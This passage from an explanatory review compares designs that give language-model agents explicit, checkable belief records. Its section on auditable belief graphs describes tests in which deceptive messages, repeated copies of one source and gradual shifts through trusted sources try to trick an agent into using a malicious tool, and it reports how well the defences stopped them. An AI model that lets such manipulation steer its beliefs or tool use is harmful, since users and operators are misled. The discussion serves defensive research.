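On the long tasks, removing the consistency check eliminated nearly all of PoS's advantage over a plain log. An explicit record evidently helps much less if nothing checks it for consistency. Stronger models gained less from PoS on household tasks, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 95.5 per cent with the best other method and 97.0 per cent with PoS.

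On the software faults, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the plain log, mostly to write and check the record. The researchers didn't test the plain log with the same number of tokens, for example by letting the model try five times and compare its answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

### Checking evidence before a belief changes

The agents in these tests worked alone, and nobody was trying to mislead them. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) design a record for agents that read web pages and messages from other agents, any of which could be deceptive. They treat belief as an "engineering abstraction", meaning an evidence-based commitment that a system stores and uses to guide its actions. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model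 itself believes anything.

The record is a graph in which each belief has five parts: its strength, how uncertain it is, the evidence for it, the reliability of the sources, and how open it is to manipulation. A language model reads an incoming message and proposes a change. Software then traces the evidence to its origin. If five websites copied a shop's opening time from one old listing, they count as one source. Finally, the software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it. It limits the size of a change to

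largest change = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty of the existing belief, r is how much the message relies on pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η sets the overall scale. If η is 1, Q is 0.4, and u and r are both 0.5, a message can change the strength of a belief by at most 0.1.

The uncertainty factor is odd because it makes the same evidence change an undecided belief less than a firm one, whereas under Bayes' rule the undecided belief would change more. A completely uncertain belief, with u equal to 1, couldn't change in strength until something else reduced its uncertainty.

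Li and colleagues tested a prototype on 400 attempts to trick GPT-4o mini into using a malicious tool. The attack succeeded in 6.5 per cent of cases without protection and in none with the belief graph. But a simple list of trusted tools also stopped every attack, so this test gives no reason to prefer the graph.

A harder test spread each attack over four rounds. Some attackers repeated one source in different forms, and others shifted a claim slightly each time through a source the system trusted. The unprotected agent accepted 74 of 240 harmful changes, a list of trusted sources let through 24, and the belief graph let through none. The graph also didn't block any of the 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. Without the checks on shared origins and on the total change over time, the graph let through 74 harmful changes, the same number as the unprotected agent. This is good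 evidence that a history of reasons can expose manipulation that no single message reveals. However, the researchers chose attacks that those checks were built to catch, and they haven't tested forged records of where evidence came from.

The larger design would also have the software judge whether agreement among many agents is genuine, but it is mostly a proposal. The paper's results on deception in the game Werewolf come from simulations that used assumed behaviour rather than language models.

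*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a stricter version of the same idea. People agree in advance on a contract that sets which kinds of evidence may change which beliefs. A program outside the model holds the beliefs and enforces the contract, so messages without valid evidence can't change the system's top answer, however many agents repeat them. This protection did not clearly improve accuracy. On 200 scientific claims, the system scored 53.0 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for answers without the contract, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary retrieval scored 61.5 per cent.

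### A web of probabilities

Knowledge graphs on the web state facts without degrees of belief. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes that every statement carry a probability and a source, so that different organisations could publish beliefs that any agent could combine. The paper reports no experiments.

In Soru's main example, a security camera sees a person with a box at a garden gate at 22:04, and an agent has to judge whether the person is a courier or a burglar. The police would supply the local burglary rate, a delivery company its usual hours, and the household its list of expected parcels. If the household cancelled an order, the agent would change its belief about that parcel and recalculate the rest.

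The statements in such a web have to fit together, and the basic rule is

if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

Every cup is a container, so any situation in which an object is a cup is also one in which it is a container. The object therefore can't be more likely to be a cup than a container. Suppose an image-recognition program breaks this rule by giving "cup" 0.9 and "container" 0.6. Soru suggests moving the numbers to the nearest pair that obeys it. If "nearest" means the smallest total squared change, both numbers end up at the same value x, which minimises

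(x − 0.9)² + (x − 0.6)²

The minimum is at the average, so both probabilities become 0.75. They are now coherent, but not necessarily accurate. If the object is a cup, the repair has moved the probability of "cup" further from the truth. The repair also leaves no chance that the object is another kind of container, such as a bowl, because the two probabilities are equal. A better repair would use information about which of the original numbers to trust.

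### The conjecture about superhuman models

Soru also offers a conjecture, which the paper calls deliberately strong, that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence while their knowledge consists of statistical associations between strings of text. To reach it, a system of any kind would need knowledge made of propositions that stay the same across wordings and languages, with probabilities that obey the rules of probability theory. Soru argues that forecasting, planning and science require a system to pick out one belief, update it, and apply it to every case it covers, and that associations between strings only approximate these operations, however much training improves the approximation.

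According to Soru, a pure language model would refute the conjecture if its probabilities stayed coherent when someone paraphrased or translated a question, and it could combine evidence from every case that a general statement covers. But it isn't clear that such a model would refute it, because Soru allows that models may already contain fragments of the required organisation in their weights. A model that passed the test might have more of this organisation. It would then meet the conjecture's requirement and refute only the stronger claim that someone has to build the organisation explicitly.

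A superhuman system with incoherent probabilities would be a more direct counterexample to Soru's conjecture. The mathematical results of 2026 come close to providing one in a single field, although formal proofs supplied much of the structure Soru asks for. People are also a difficulty for the conjecture, because they regularly break the rules of probability and still do science. Soru doesn't explain why exceeding human ability should require a coherence that humans lack.

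### Where the designs stand

| Design | Tested or proposed | What writes the record | What connects it to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | Tested on two small simulated tasks | A fixed formula | The model sees only the record, but may choose badly |
| EvoBelief | Tested in four simulated environments | Mostly code written for each environment | Code can replace the model's choice |
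| PoS | Tested on four benchmarks | The language model, which also checks it | The record and instructions in the prompt |
| Auditable belief graph | Prototype tested; group design only simulated | A language model, with software checks | Software blocks unsupported changes and the actions that depend on them |
| Belief revision contracts | Tested on question answering and in simulations | A program that follows rules set in advance | The program controls the official answer |
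| Semantic Bayesian World Models | Proposed only | Programs that extract statements from text | Left open |

### Errors on the way into the record

Any design that learns from text has to turn the text into entries in its record, and a wrong entry can do more harm than a passing mistake because the system will use it again. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes this problem for a related kind of record, a graph of goals and the steps each one requires. In its example, a language model built the graph from 514 pages of a Minecraft wiki. The graph was meant to correct the model's mistakes about the order of steps, but a model prone to those mistakes had written it. The paper recommends treating such a graph as a hypothesis that still needs checking.

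PoS has the same weakness, because one model both writes and checks the record. The check can catch a contradiction, but if the model misreads an ambiguous message when writing the record, it may misread it the same way when checking. The belief graph can verify where a document came from, but not whether the document is true or whether the model understood it.

Having code read the observations doesn't remove the problem. In a simulated greenhouse, an early version of EvoBelief correctly learned which nutrients made seeds grow. It then saw nothing grow in suitable soil, treated this as a counterexample, and retired the rule. The agent couldn't see that the soil had no seed in it. The record made the mistake easy to trace afterwards but didn't prevent it.

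### Possibilities that nobody listed

The Belief-State Engine can't assign probability to a state that isn't on its list. Suppose the missing keys are in a coat pocket, but the list includes only the drawer and the bag. After a failed search of the drawer, the engine gives the bag a probability of 5/6. If a search of the bag also fails, both places return to their starting probability of one half, and the engine could keep directing the search back and forth between them indefinitely. Adding "somewhere else" with a starting probability of 10 per cent would help, because its probability would rise to about 36 per cent after the two failed searches, but the engine still wouldn't suggest looking in the coat.

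The contracts also need a fixed list of answers. Alqithami suggests letting new evidence add an answer, but the paper's proofs don't cover that step. EvoBelief can form rules that nobody wrote in advance, but only from the kinds of condition and effect its code can recognise. PoS and the belief graph can record almost anything a sentence can express, but a model's stated confidence in one sentence may be inconsistent with its confidence in the others.

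### The cost of exact answers

Exact updating quickly becomes impractical as the number of machines grows. Six machines that are each vulnerable or secure have 64 possible joint states, but 30 have more than a billion. In the general case, the engine's first step compares every old state with every new one, which for 30 machines would take about a billion billion multiplications per update.

Soru's proposal would cover far more than 30 statements. Exact answers would require adding up the probabilities of every possible world in which a statement is true, which is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Practical versions would have to take advantage of most statements being unrelated, or use a sample of possible worlds. Either way, the answers would usually be approximate, which would weaken the guarantee of coherence that justified the design.

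### A model that acts against its record

A model can read a record of beliefs without following it. Chattopadhayay and Halder's theorem is consistent with a model seeing that the keys are probably in the bag and searching the drawer anyway. Alqithami says that a contract governs the official belief, not the model's private reasoning.

This gap can be large, as in EvoBelief, where the acting model never sees the learned rules. The model proposes an action, and code replaces it when a confirmed rule supports a different one. With Haiku and no memory, the system made 707 household decisions under a confirmed rule. In 324 of them, it took a different action from the one the model had proposed, and the model received no notice of the change.

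These rules meet Brian Smith's condition, because people can read them as statements and they cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge. But the beliefs belong to the whole system. The language model inside it may still predict that the mug can be cooled from across the kitchen, and it would presumably act on that prediction again if someone removed the code.
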